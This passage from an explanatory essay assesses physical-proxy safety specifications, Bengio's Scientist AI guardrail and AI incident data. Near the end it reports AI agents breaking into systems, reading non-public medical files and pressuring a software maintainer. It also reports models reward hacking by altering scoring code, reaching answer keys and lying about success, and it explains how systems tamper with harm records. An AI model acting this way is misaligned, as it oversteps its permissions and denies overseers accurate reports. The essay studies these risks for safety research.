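The difficulty comes partly from the number of possible lists. Ten zeros and ones make 1,024 lists, so the true list starts with a weight of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee therefore needs α below about 0.00005, and the theorem provides no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. A guardrail with a real guarantee is likely to be extremely cautious, even in a toy problem.

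When the threshold was 10%, the agent often died even if the guardrail used the true theory, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

With this approach, nobody has to write a definition of harm, but developers still need a process that produces trustworthy information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. Theories about harm and theories about recorded harm also fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, which matters if an AI can tamper with the records. Definitions remain relevant, since H could be harm as defined by Beckers or Richens. However, one yes-or-no variable cannot represent the difference between a bruise and a death, so a useful system would need several variables with different thresholds.

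### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio has since included the idea in Scientist AI, a larger design for a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using this system as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It could also reject questions with almost impossible premises, where conditional probabilities become unreliable.

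In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes the guardrail's central question as whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to companies' existing models.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics of the central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Predictor's training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Training never rewards it for how its answers affect the world.

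The guardrail uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely releasing it is to cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, and compares this with the risk if it gives no answer. If releasing the number carries a 30% risk, the system withholds it.

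A baseline has therefore returned, this time in the form of silence. The 2026 paper compares the two risks by their odds, p/(1 − p), and withholds an answer that multiplies the odds of harm by more than a set factor. This has some odd consequences:

| Risk without an answer | Risk with an answer | The odds grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 42 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

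If the permitted factor were 2, the system would release the answer in the second row, which adds ten percentage points of risk, and withhold the answer in the third row, which adds almost none. Designers could correct this with a second limit on the absolute increase. The guardrail also compares only total probabilities, so if H is the patient's death, advice to use treatment 2 would pass because it lowers the chance of death from 50% to 20%. To detect the patients that treatment 2 kills, designers would have to define H as "the treatment causes a death that would not otherwise have happened", which requires a causal definition like those of Beckers or Richens.

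The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor, so Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training begins, among those with similar training scores, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would need many false "safe" judgments that fit together, and that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. Both claims are supported by argument rather than measurement. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the paper proposes experiments to test them.

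The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of larger agents built around the Predictor. A robot that breaks someone's arm because of one wrong estimate has made an honest mistake, so the bound does not cover the kind of injury that force limits handle best. The bound is also relative to the training data, so even a perfectly honest Predictor may underestimate a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

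The Predictor's probabilities must also be consistent. Suppose it gives a 2% chance that an answer leads to harm. When the question is split into stages, however, it gives a 10% chance that the user is malicious, a 40% chance of harm if the user is malicious, and no chance of harm otherwise, which makes 4%. If the limit is 3%, whether the answer is allowed depends on how the question is phrased. The Predictor's training penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models avoid them without this training, and notes that earlier studies found language models' estimates violating even simpler rules of probability.

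The choice of H affects how useful the guarantee is. Bengio and colleagues treat a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as a record of what someone said, and do not claim that the Predictor will converge on moral truth. Their accuracy guarantees apply only to statements that are definitely true or false. "This advice harmed her" may not be such a statement, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which default to compare the outcome with. "At least ten people die within a year" is definitely true or false, but it is again a condition on physical states.

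## What physical proxies leave out

Conditions on physical states can only prevent harms that show up in physical states early enough for someone to act, and many harms from AI do not. For example, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how the Dutch Tax Authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, using a risk prediction system that treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. Thousands of households fell into debt, but no force, noise level, river flow or voltage had to leave its permitted range for this to happen.

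Finding out how common the problem is requires going beyond one case and measuring coverage, meaning the share of recognised harms in which some monitored physical quantity would have left its permitted range in time.

### Measuring coverage

Take a collection of n harms. Let cᵢ be 1 if a monitored quantity would have left its range in time to prevent harm i, and 0 otherwise. Then:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

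"In time" means, for a verifier, that the world model predicts the violation before the system acts and, for a monitor, that the reading changes while somebody can still intervene. In the Cruise crash, the wheel slip came early enough to shorten the dragging but too late to prevent the impact.

This formula counts every harm equally, which is rarely what people want. Giving each harm a weight wᵢ for its severity changes the formula to:

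weighted coverage = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a collection contains 99 insulting messages and one fatal accident, and the physical limits would have prevented only the accident. Unweighted coverage is 1%. If a death counts 10,000 times as much as an insult, weighted coverage is 99%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the weights are given with it.

Incident collections record what kind of harm happened, but not whether a sensor would have given warning, so the share of incidents with physical harm is only a rough estimate of the share that physical proxies would cover. The estimate is too high when the physical harm comes at the very end of an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, mentions Amazon's Alexa encouraging a child to touch a live electrical outlet. The danger was physical, but the system's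 only output was a spoken sentence. The estimate is too low when a non-physical harm depends on an unusual physical step that a limit could have blocked.

### What the incident collections count

The largest public source is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of news and other public reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reported that it held more than 1,200 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, the number of reports grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

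Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted some of these incidents by hand. They call a harm tangible if it is material and a third party can observe and verify it, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harms include violations of privacy, unequal treatment and psychological harm. "Tangible" is broader than "physical" because it includes financial loss, such as the debts of the Dutch families, which no physical limit would have caught.

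Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. The annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and less often about intangible harms. In one case they discussed, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. People would disagree about whether this harmed the fans or the referee, or only disappointed the fans.

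AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an early round of coding that covered about 100 incidents, lists 19 with social or political harm, 18 with psychological harm, 17 with physical harm, 16 with harm to civil liberties and 12 with financial harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts*, from a later round, show 82 incidents involving systems used in information and communication, 28 in transport and storage, and 3 in manufacturing. Limits on force and stopping distance were designed for transport and manufacturing. CSET ended this work in June 2024, after coding nearly 300 incidents.

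A language model now classifies incidents for MIT's AI Incident Tracker. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports and identifies the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm without the reporters' commentary, which had led to mistakes.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents that the tracker held on 10 June 2026. The largest group was the 567 incidents involving malicious actors. Another 314 involved failures and limitations of AI systems, 243 discrimination and toxicity, 196 misinformation, and 112 privacy and security. These groups describe sources of risk, so a fatal car crash and a chatbot's wrong answer can both count as system failures. The severity ratings are more useful for estimating coverage.

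Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each of ten kinds. Giudici and colleagues calculate an index of how strongly the ratings for each kind bunch together. Environmental, infrastructure, property and physical harm have the highest values, but their ratings bunch together at the lowest level, "negligible", which includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If every rating were negligible, the index would be 0.462, and for environmental harm it is 0.461. These high values are therefore not a reason to put physical limits first. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean that a harm is more severe or more common.

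Working backwards from the index gives a rough estimate of how many ratings are above negligible. If R is the index and the direct, indirect and inferred ratings have a similar spread, the share lies between:

0.8 − √3 R and 2 − 2.5√3 R

The result is a range because the index also depends on how the other ratings are spread over the four higher levels.

| Kind of harm | Index | Estimated share of ratings above negligible |
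|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 18–44% |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 16–40% |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 14–36% |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 13–32% |
| Financial | 0.391 | 12–31% |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 7–18% |
| Physical | 0.438 | 4–10% |
| Property | 0.450 | 2–5% |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | about 1% |
| Environmental | 0.461 | less than 0.5% |

The paper rates direct financial harm as negligible in exactly 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents. That leaves about 22% with a different rating, which is well inside the estimated range. Together, the four physical kinds of harm at the bottom of the table account for at most about 17% of incidents. If every incident counts equally, physical proxies therefore probably cover less than a quarter of this collection, and even less if many of the physical harms would have given no warning.

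In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Harms to autonomy, mostly impersonation, were the most common, while one of the charts omits environmental harms because there were too few. Most of the people harmed had not used the system. A limit that protects people near a machine does not protect someone in another city whose face appears in a fake video.

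The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that scans 150,000 news sources. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the results into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The paper tracks each theme's share of media coverage, so it measures what happens to people only indirectly, through what journalists write about.

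### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

All these collections depend heavily on what somebody chose to report. Hoffmann expects the AI Incident Database to contain too many attention-grabbing cases and too few duller ones, such as a system that works as intended but harms people where an organisation uses it. More than 99% of the articles in the database were in English when Hoffmann and Frase checked in 2023. Developers rarely publish problems they find before release, so those are mostly missing.

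The mix of reports also changes over time. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. A surge in reports of fake videos lowers the share that involves physical harm, even if robots and cars injure as many people as before. A few years of widespread household robot use could raise that share again.

Slow harms are harder to count because they have no single date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* says its scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy consumption, students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Adding the missing slow harms could move the coverage figure in either direction, because energy consumption is easy to measure physically but damage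 to a friendship is not.

The machine coding also adds errors. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT says the classifier now agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article supporting this has not been published yet. Errors of this size could considerably change the estimate for a kind of harm where fewer than one rating in ten is above negligible.

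The tracker has grown from ten kinds of harm to 13, after MIT added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Limits on force, pollution or voltage would miss most incidents in all three. A coverage figure based on the original ten would have been too high because it left these harms out.

These biases make it unwise to quote a precise figure, but they are unlikely to reverse the general result that most reported harms are not physical. That result holds with both hand coding and machine coding, and for both AI in general and generative AI alone.

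### Agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The same year, agents gained access to non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents pressured a real person who maintains software that others use.

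These actions crossed no obvious physical limit. Breaking into a computer system does not strike anybody or pollute anything, and it need not disturb the power supply. Everything a computer does has physical effects, such as changing voltages inside a chip. But an official who may read a patient's record and an intruder who may not can cause almost the same voltage changes when they open it. They differ in whether they have permission, so no voltage threshold can separate them. Limiting the electricity the agents use would not help either, since useful work can require just as much.

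Measures based on boundaries around people can also miss some harms. Critch's measure of exfiltration is meant to detect private information leaving a person, but the contents of a medical file left the patient earlier, through conversations and tests. When the file later moves from one computer to another, nothing crosses the patient's boundary. Messages to a software maintainer arrive through the eyes, which are a proper route into a person in Critch's model, so even very unpleasant messages count as ordinary perception.

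An intrusion can still lead to physical harm later. If it shut down a hospital's computers, a physical proxy such as a limit on treatment delays might detect the harm, but only after the intrusion had succeeded and patients had started waiting.

### Harms without a physical threshold

Privacy incidents can cause many kinds of non-physical harm. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) sorts the harms from real incidents into eight kinds, only one of which is physical. The other seven include economic, reputational and psychological harm, discrimination and mass surveillance.

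Deception also leaves physical readings unchanged. In 2019, criminals used a deepfake of a voice on the telephone to defraud a British company of several hundred thousand dollars. A cloned voice can be exactly as loud as the real one. In 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly lowered American share prices, although there had been no explosion.

Discrimination can be measured statistically, across many decisions. CSET's annotators found unequal treatment by race in 43 incidents and by sex in 21. A single rejected job application may look normal, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares rejection rates between groups. A specification could limit the difference in those rates, but checking it would require records of people's race or sex.

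Losing a livelihood eventually causes physical harm if someone can no longer afford food or heating, but by then the person may have lost a career and a home. Where welfare payments are generous, the loss might never breach the physical limits. Companies can also suffer losses. Hoffmann describes accusations that online marketplaces such as Amazon India rigged their search results to favour their own products, which takes income from competitors without physically affecting anything they own.

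Limits on the physical signs of mental suffering, such as poor sleep and a fast heartbeat, could also rule out harmless experiences, since exercise and falling in love raise the heart rate too. Monitoring these signs would also require sensors on everybody, which would itself be a serious invasion of privacy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* finds that psychological harms are more varied than physical ones and concludes that preventing them takes several layers of safeguards, from a product's design to getting help when a conversation goes wrong.

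Finally, physical proxies leave out the gradual loss of human control, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. This could happen through many ordinary decisions that each save money or improve a service, without any AI system attacking anyone.

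### A healthy and powerless population

On two hypothetical islands, AI systems run the farms, hospitals, courts and power stations. Everyone on both islands has good food, clean air and water, medical care and a comfortable home. Nobody's body or house is ever invaded. The islanders vote every year on whether to keep the arrangement, and so far they have always kept it. If they voted to end it, the systems on one island would shut down, while those on the other would keep running.

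The physical readings from the two islands can be identical for as long as people keep voting yes. Let x(τ) be the complete record of those readings over a history τ. If a specification's score depends only on x, then:

x(τ₁) = x(τ₂) implies score(τ₁) = score(τ₂)

So if the islands have the same readings, they get the same score, even with more accurate sensors or stricter thresholds. An incident database would not show the difference either, because nothing has happened that a journalist could report.

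Everyone on the powerless island has got what they voted for, so some people might say that nobody there has been harmed yet. But the islanders' children may want something else, and they will have no way to get it. This case is also harder than the familiar objection that a finite list permits some dystopia, because the islanders are well looked after and their care could continue indefinitely.

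The islands differ in what would happen if people voted no, and a specification can refer to that. For example, it could require the systems to shut down within a day whenever a majority votes no. A verifier could then distinguish the islands by setting the vote to "no" in the world model and calculating what follows, without waiting for the islanders to change their minds.

It would still not establish that people have much power. If nobody remembers how to grow food, switching the systems off would mean starving. The systems might also influence what people read and discuss so thoroughly that a "no" vote never becomes likely. A fuller condition would have to cover people's ability to live without the systems and to form their own opinions, and nobody has a measure of either that is as clear as decibels. Dalrymple wanted to formalise respect for autonomy and inclusion in cooperation to address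 this sort of problem, but under his definition of piercing a boundary, people born on the powerless island could count as living normally.

### Replies from supporters

Supporters of physical limits can reply that they want to prevent catastrophes, not every harm, and this is a good answer to much of the incident data. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which an automated system was implicated, killed 346 people. Under any reasonable weighting, preventing those crashes matters more than preventing hundreds of offensive pictures. The incident collections also contain no case of human extinction, so low coverage of past incidents is not evidence that Dalrymple's list would fail to prevent extinction.

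The reply is a weaker defence of guaranteed-safe AI as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss disinformation, unfair treatment, invasions of privacy and surveillance as well as threats to human survival, and propose their approach for "solving this problem in general". They also name permanent disempowerment as a danger of advanced AI. The powerless island is therefore the kind of catastrophe they want to prevent, but physical limits alone would permit it.

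Another reply is that catastrophes which begin with deception or hacking usually have to pass through the physical world. Someone who tricks a laboratory into making a dangerous virus still needs the laboratory to make it. CSET's researchers use "chain of harm" for the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. A limit can be placed on any link in that chain, so a DNA synthesiser that rejects the order can prevent the harm even if the deception is undetectable.

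A physical proxy works when the physical step it measures is both necessary for the harm and unusual otherwise. A DNA sequence on a forbidden list meets both conditions reasonably well. A dangerous AI system needs electricity for a data centre, but hospitals and film studios use data centres too, so a limit low enough to stop the dangerous system would also stop many other uses. Gradual disempowerment may have no unusual physical step. A company that replaces its managers with software, for example, uses the same offices and perhaps less power.

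Supporters can also extend specifications from physical quantities to the states of computer systems. This is the most useful reply to the 2026 incidents, and it fits ARIA's move towards cybersecurity. A rule for medical files might be:

G (agent opens file → agent has permission for that file)

The condition is exact, and a verifier can check software against it without measuring anything physical. A similar rule could forbid agents in a test from connecting to any outside computer. Such rules would have prevented the access to Medicare files and the intrusion at Hugging Face if they had covered everything the agents could do and the proofs had matched the real systems.

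Someone still has to record the permissions correctly. If a hospital's settings mistakenly allow anyone to open a confidential file, an agent can read it without breaking the rule. The extension also covers only part of the gap. Privacy and security account for 112 of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed, or about 7%. Most of the deception in these collections needs no unauthorised access, because a person can make a fake video with software they are allowed to use. The Dutch Tax Authority may also have been entitled to open the files of the families it wrongly accused.

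The software maintainer example raises the same problem. Agents that are allowed to contact people can pressure one of them without breaking any rule about files or connections. A specification that forbids this would need to define pressure. A limit of five messages a week would be easy to check, but it would still allow a threatening message.

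## What happens when a system optimises around the proxies

Besides allowing a threatening message, a limit of five messages a week can fail in a second way. Among ordinary people, the number of messages may be a fair measure of pressure, because those who pester someone usually write often. But an AI system that had to win over the maintainer with only five messages would search for the five most effective ones, and the number of messages would no longer track the pressure on the maintainer.

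A missing limit and a limit that fails under optimisation need different repairs. If a specification omits river pollution, engineers can add a limit once somebody notices. But a limit that worked well in the past may fail when a capable system searches for plans that satisfy the specification, because the system can find plans that nobody would have tried by accident.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

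Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The regressional kind comes from ordinary error. Suppose a plan's score is its true safety plus a random error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. A plan that scores 3 then has an expected true safety of only 1.5, because high-scoring plans tend to have errors in their favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and says this kind seems the easiest to overcome, since one can estimate the error and discount the score.

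*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, that is, on how common very large errors are. If they are not rare enough, the highest scores may come mostly from errors.

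In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the proxy's old relationship to harm no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A limit on measured wind speed would therefore give the least protection in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

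The causal kind occurs when someone acts on the measure and breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher can raise a pupil's grade without teaching the pupil anything. An AI system responsible for a vaccine shipment could cool the thermometer and leave the vaccine warm.

The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward. A factory that knows where the city keeps its air monitor might release smoke only when the wind blows away from the monitor.

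A safety margin like the microphone's 2 decibels guards against regressional Goodhart effects, but not against a system that changes how the reading relates to the harm.

### Why omitted goods lose out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimisation can also ruin things that a proxy simply leaves out. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
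- The system's objective counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L.
- All the attributes draw on limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute.
- The objective never changes, and the system eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

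This need not be a disaster if the lowest possible value is tolerable. Their second theorem shows when the loss has no limit. It assumes that, for any level of welfare, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Optimisation then eventually takes welfare below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever algorithm the system uses and whichever attributes its designers chose to include.

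Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, those rise to about 7.1 each while the other two end at zero, for a total of 14.1. Welfare rises at first and then falls, so the early results look encouraging.

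Optimisation can also magnify a mistake in how the proxy values something it does include. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. The final goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent can average M/20 by staying there forever, more than it would average by moving on to the final goal. Many physical proxies also measure a means rather than an end. A full reservoir matters because people drink from it, but a system rewarded for the water level might never release any for drinking.

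These mathematical models are only as informative as their assumptions. Goods do not always compete, for instance, since cleaner air also improves health. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that research on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, has not directly addressed which models would be informative about the most extreme cases. The theorems show how unlimited losses could arise, but not how likely they are.

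### A budget of ten units

In guaranteed-safe AI, the safety proxy is a constraint on how the system does a separate task, not a quantity for it to maximise. A small example shows how much this helps.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and has 10 units of effort to divide between output, measured safety and a good that nobody measures, such as the staff's ability to run the plant without it. The specification requires at least 3 units of measured safety. With x, y and z for the three amounts, the system has to solve:

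maximise x, subject to x + y + z ≤ 10, y ≥ 3 and z ≥ 0

Optimising the proxy yields 7 units of output, 3 of measured safety and none of the unmeasured good. Suppose true welfare is ln x + ln y + ln z, where x, y and z are the amounts of these three goods. The logarithms mean that an extra unit of a good matters less when there is already plenty of it, and that losing all of any one good is ruinous.

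| Plan | Output | Measured safety | Unmeasured good | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.61 |
| Most output that leaves 1 unit unmeasured | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.89 |
| Most output that leaves 0.1 units unmeasured | 6.9 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Most output | 7 | 3 | 0 | −∞ |

All four plans meet the specification, so a verifier could issue a valid proof for any of them. A stricter specification does not help. If the minimum for measured safety rises to 5, the system produces 5 units of output and still leaves nothing for the unmeasured good.

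Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be bounded partly to relieve this kind of pressure, and a bound does relieve the pressure that comes from the specification itself. A system told to maximise measured safety would spend all 10 units of effort on it and produce nothing. With the bound, it has no reason to spend more than 3. But the task still gives it a reason to take effort from everything else.

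The task also pushes measured safety down to exactly 3. This matters when a threshold was tolerable partly because most people stayed well within it. A factory manager may keep noise below NIOSH's limit out of habit or caution. A system that saves money on noise control would settle at the limit, where workers face the full 8% excess risk.

### Relieving the pressure

Designers can also bound the task. If the system only has to produce 4 units of output, it can meet both requirements with 7 units of effort. If the other 3 go to the unmeasured good, welfare is 3.58, almost as high as with the even split. But the specification doesn't require this, and the system might instead keep them in reserve in case a machine breaks down, especially if it must be nearly certain of meeting the target.

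A limit on the system's total resources is more reliable. If the system may use only 7 of the 10 units, the other 3 stay with people, even when its task is to maximise output. The limit protects the unmeasured good without anyone having to define it, but only if that good depends on the limited resource. A cap on the plant's budget, for example, would not stop staff from losing skills they no longer practise.

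Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a stronger version in which the system must not change any attribute the proxy omits. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy then also increases welfare. They acknowledge that it is difficult to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

Conservative conditions are the most secure remedy in principle. If a condition really is sufficient to prevent a harm, no plan can meet it and still cause that harm, however hard the system searches. But it is difficult to find a sufficient condition that still lets the system do useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. That might suit a program that proves mathematical theorems, but a system that balances a power grid has to influence the grid.

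They also suggest using several specifications at once, which helps if the specifications have different gaps. Suppose three teams each write one, and each specification independently misses 10% of dangerous plans. Together they miss one dangerous plan in a thousand, which is a large improvement against accidents. But a system that examines 10,000 dangerous plans will find, on average, ten that pass all three specifications, and if one of those also does best at the task, the system will choose it. The gaps are also unlikely to be independent, because the teams probably share training, data and assumptions. If all three teams forget the staff's skills, combining their specifications won't close that gap.

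A short time horizon limits how far optimisation can go before people review the results. Suppose the plant starts with the even split, and each week the system moves one unit of effort from the unmeasured good to output. Welfare falls by 0.09 in the first week, 0.35 in the second and 1.21 in the third. Weekly reviews could stop the process while the damage is still small, but the first week's loss is the easiest to miss.

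Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular reviews can guarantee improvement if people give the system a new objective each time, made up of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. In the plant, those are the scarcest goods. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and must never waste resources. If it could waste resources, the best worst-case policy would be to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its objective. People also need to see what is happening to the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody measures them.

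A system may also find a plan that is safe only if people behave conveniently, for example if a driver always reports a broken refrigerator. The proposal to model people by the full set of things they might do addresses this problem. When the model also allows the driver to say nothing, the verifier rejects any plan that relies on the report.

Assuming the worst about what people might do makes it harder for a system to exploit errors in predicting them, but it can hide manipulation. Suppose the specification compares the worst case under a plan with the worst case if the system does nothing. If a driver might stay silent anyway, both worst cases already include that silence. A system that persuades the driver to stay silent therefore makes the bad outcome far more likely without changing the worst case. To detect this, the model needs some information about how likely people are to take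 each action, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

### Tampering with the record of harm

A system can also satisfy a limit by interfering with the measurement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example that DeepMind researchers collected. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, but instead hovered in front of it so that it appeared to a human observer to have succeeded.

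Bengio and colleagues give a simple way to represent this. They divide the next state of the world into two parts:

s′ = (s′_harm, s′_rest)

The first part, s′_harm, determines whether harm has occurred, and the second, s′_rest, contains everything else. Normally the record of harm depends only on s′_harm. But some values of s′_rest that are difficult to reach can make the record show no harm when harm has occurred. For the headphones, s′_harm is the sound at the eardrum, while s′_rest includes whether something is covering the microphone. If the microphone is covered, a 95-decibel sound might register as 70 decibels.

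Tampering can also mislead a guardrail that learns about harm from records. Suppose the records have been accurate so far, and the guardrail gives equal weight to a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm. Then the system hurts someone and hides it from the records. The theory about actual harm gave this false record a probability of 1%, and the theory about recorded harm gave it 99%. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the theory about actual harm drops from 50% to 1%. A guardrail with α = 0.05 would discard that theory and then predict only what the records will show.

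The guardrail therefore has to block the first attempt at tampering. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the set of theories the guardrail uses will very probably still include the correct one at that point. If that theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the attempt. They leave open how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimates.

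Dalrymple answered in the Open Agency Architecture that model checking already rules out tampering with physical sensors, because it covers the entire world model, not just the readings. The system that chooses the policy also gets all its information from the world model, so a false reading in the real world cannot reward it during training. If the model includes the eardrum, the microphone and the possibility of covering the microphone, the verifier will detect when the sound at the eardrum is too loud, whatever the microphone records.

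This is a strong answer for every route the model contains. But engineers might have modelled the microphone only as a device whose reading is within 2 decibels of the true level. That model doesn't include the possibility of covering the microphone, so a plan that happens to cover it looks safe. Dalrymple recognised a related danger, that an AI system might notice where the model could not be quite right and work out how the real world must differ. He thought there would be few such errors and that people could fix them.

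Better hardware would block some of the ways a system could game its proxies. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss sensors that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so that nobody can pass off later readings as genuine. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Even a tamper-proof sensor can give a misleading reading. For example, a thermometer next to a lorry's cold-air vent can work perfectly while the medicine at the other end spoils.

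### How often current models exploit flawed measures

Developers train and test AI models with measures such as whether a program passes a set of automated checks. Models sometimes score well in ways the developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, brings together several recent estimates:

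- METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode. The report covered February and March 2026.
- In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer rather than working one out.
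- Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people using coding agents for real work. It looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the monitoring of their work, and classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

The percentages are not comparable because METR's figure counts attempts to cheat, Cursor's is a share of successful solutions, and Transluce's covers only the worst cases in ordinary use. Cursor's figure also depends on another model's judgment.

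Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In a test that METR reported in 2025, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. Although METR had tested its tasks on humans and AI agents to make them robust to cheating, its *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* describes models that changed the scoring code or gained access to the answers used to check their work.

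More capable models use more sophisticated exploits, according to Rogero, but they do not always cheat more often. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more often, except for GPT models. The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking.

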